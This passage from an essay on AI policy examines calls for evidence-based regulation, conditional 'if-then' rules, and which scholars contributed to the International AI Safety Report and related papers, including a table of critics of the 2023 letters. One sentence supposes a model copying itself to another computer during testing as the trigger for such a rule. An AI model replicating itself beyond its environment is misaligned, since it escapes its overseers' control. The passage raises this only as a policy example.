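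Calls for evidence can also become an excuse for doing nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites both the 2024 website and an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". Bommasani and his co-authors recognise the danger, recalling that tobacco companies exploited inconclusive studies to delay regulation. They conclude that governments should actively produce evidence instead of waiting for it.

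Both *Science* papers support rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a government might decide now that a developer must stop and add safeguards if its model copies itself to another computer during testing. Someone who expects this to happen next year can support the rule, and so can someone who expects it never to happen, because then the rule would impose almost no burden. Such rules suit the two camps unusually well because they differ mostly about probabilities. The rules wouldn't settle how much money or attention each danger should get in the meantime, and people would still have to agree on the test.

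Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* reports that the scholars want policymakers to help scientists form a consensus despite "striking divides in the AI community on core issues", none of which their paper settles.

### What contributors to a long report endorse

Everyone who signed the one-sentence extinction statement endorsed that sentence, including Bruce Schneier, who regretted signing two days later. Contributors to the Safety Report have endorsed much less. According to its disclaimer, the 2025 edition does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. The contributors jointly say that they still disagree on questions "minor and major". Narayanan's name on the list therefore shows that he thought the work worth advising on, but not that he accepts its account of loss of control.

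This arrangement lets people cooperate without pretending to agree, and it shows readers the evidence for each claim, which a letter of a few hundred words can't do. But it also makes the report's position less clear. The report describes experts who find loss of control implausible, likely or somewhere in between, which covers nearly every possible opinion. The summary doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view, so a policymaker can't tell whether the sceptics are half the field or a small minority.

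Bengio has chaired every edition of the report. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the first two, had co-written the paper on extreme risks and then helped coordinate the Singapore text. Senior advisers and reviewers comment on drafts, but the writers and the chair decide which comments to use. An AI ethics scholar who advises on the report may therefore have little influence over what it covers, as the removal of the chapter on bias suggests.

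Bengio's best defense of the Safety Report is that its writers come from many institutions and are independent of the governments that support it. The writing group for 2026 included Sayash Kapoor, who had rejected the pause letter, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed statements from both camps in 2023. Still, the Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the paper on extreme risks are not three independent confirmations of the same view, because some of the same people led them.

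### Critics of the letters who took part

Some prominent critics of the 2023 letters did contribute to these documents:

| Scholar | Response to the appeals of 2023 | Safety Report | *Science* paper on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan | Rejected a pause; "not convinced" that extinction risk was a global priority | Senior adviser, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Author |
| Sayash Kapoor | Rejected a pause | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | Not an author |
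| Alondra Nelson | Signed three counter-statements | Senior adviser, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Author |
| Deborah Raji | Signed three counter-statements | Writer, 2024 and 2025 | Not an author |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Signed the FAccT statement | No listed role | Author |

Narayanan is the clearest case, while Nelson, Raji and Venkatasubramanian may never have been invited to sign the pause letter or the extinction statement.

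Four of these five, all except Nelson, belong to the group of 16 fairness and accountability researchers, none of whom signed the Global Call. A quarter of that group helped with at least one of these documents, so a missing signature is weak evidence that someone won't work with the other camp.

A report may suit these scholars better because they can argue over a paragraph before publication and don't have to endorse a demand. A simpler explanation could be that Bengio's team evidently asked some of them to take part, while the Global Call's organisers may not have.

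Other critics stayed away or were never invited. Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Meredith Whittaker are not among the contributors to any edition of the Safety Report, the 2025 Singapore Consensus or either *Science* paper. The 2026 Safety Report, which no longer has a section on bias, lists Narayanan, Kapoor and Nelson as contributors, but not Raji.
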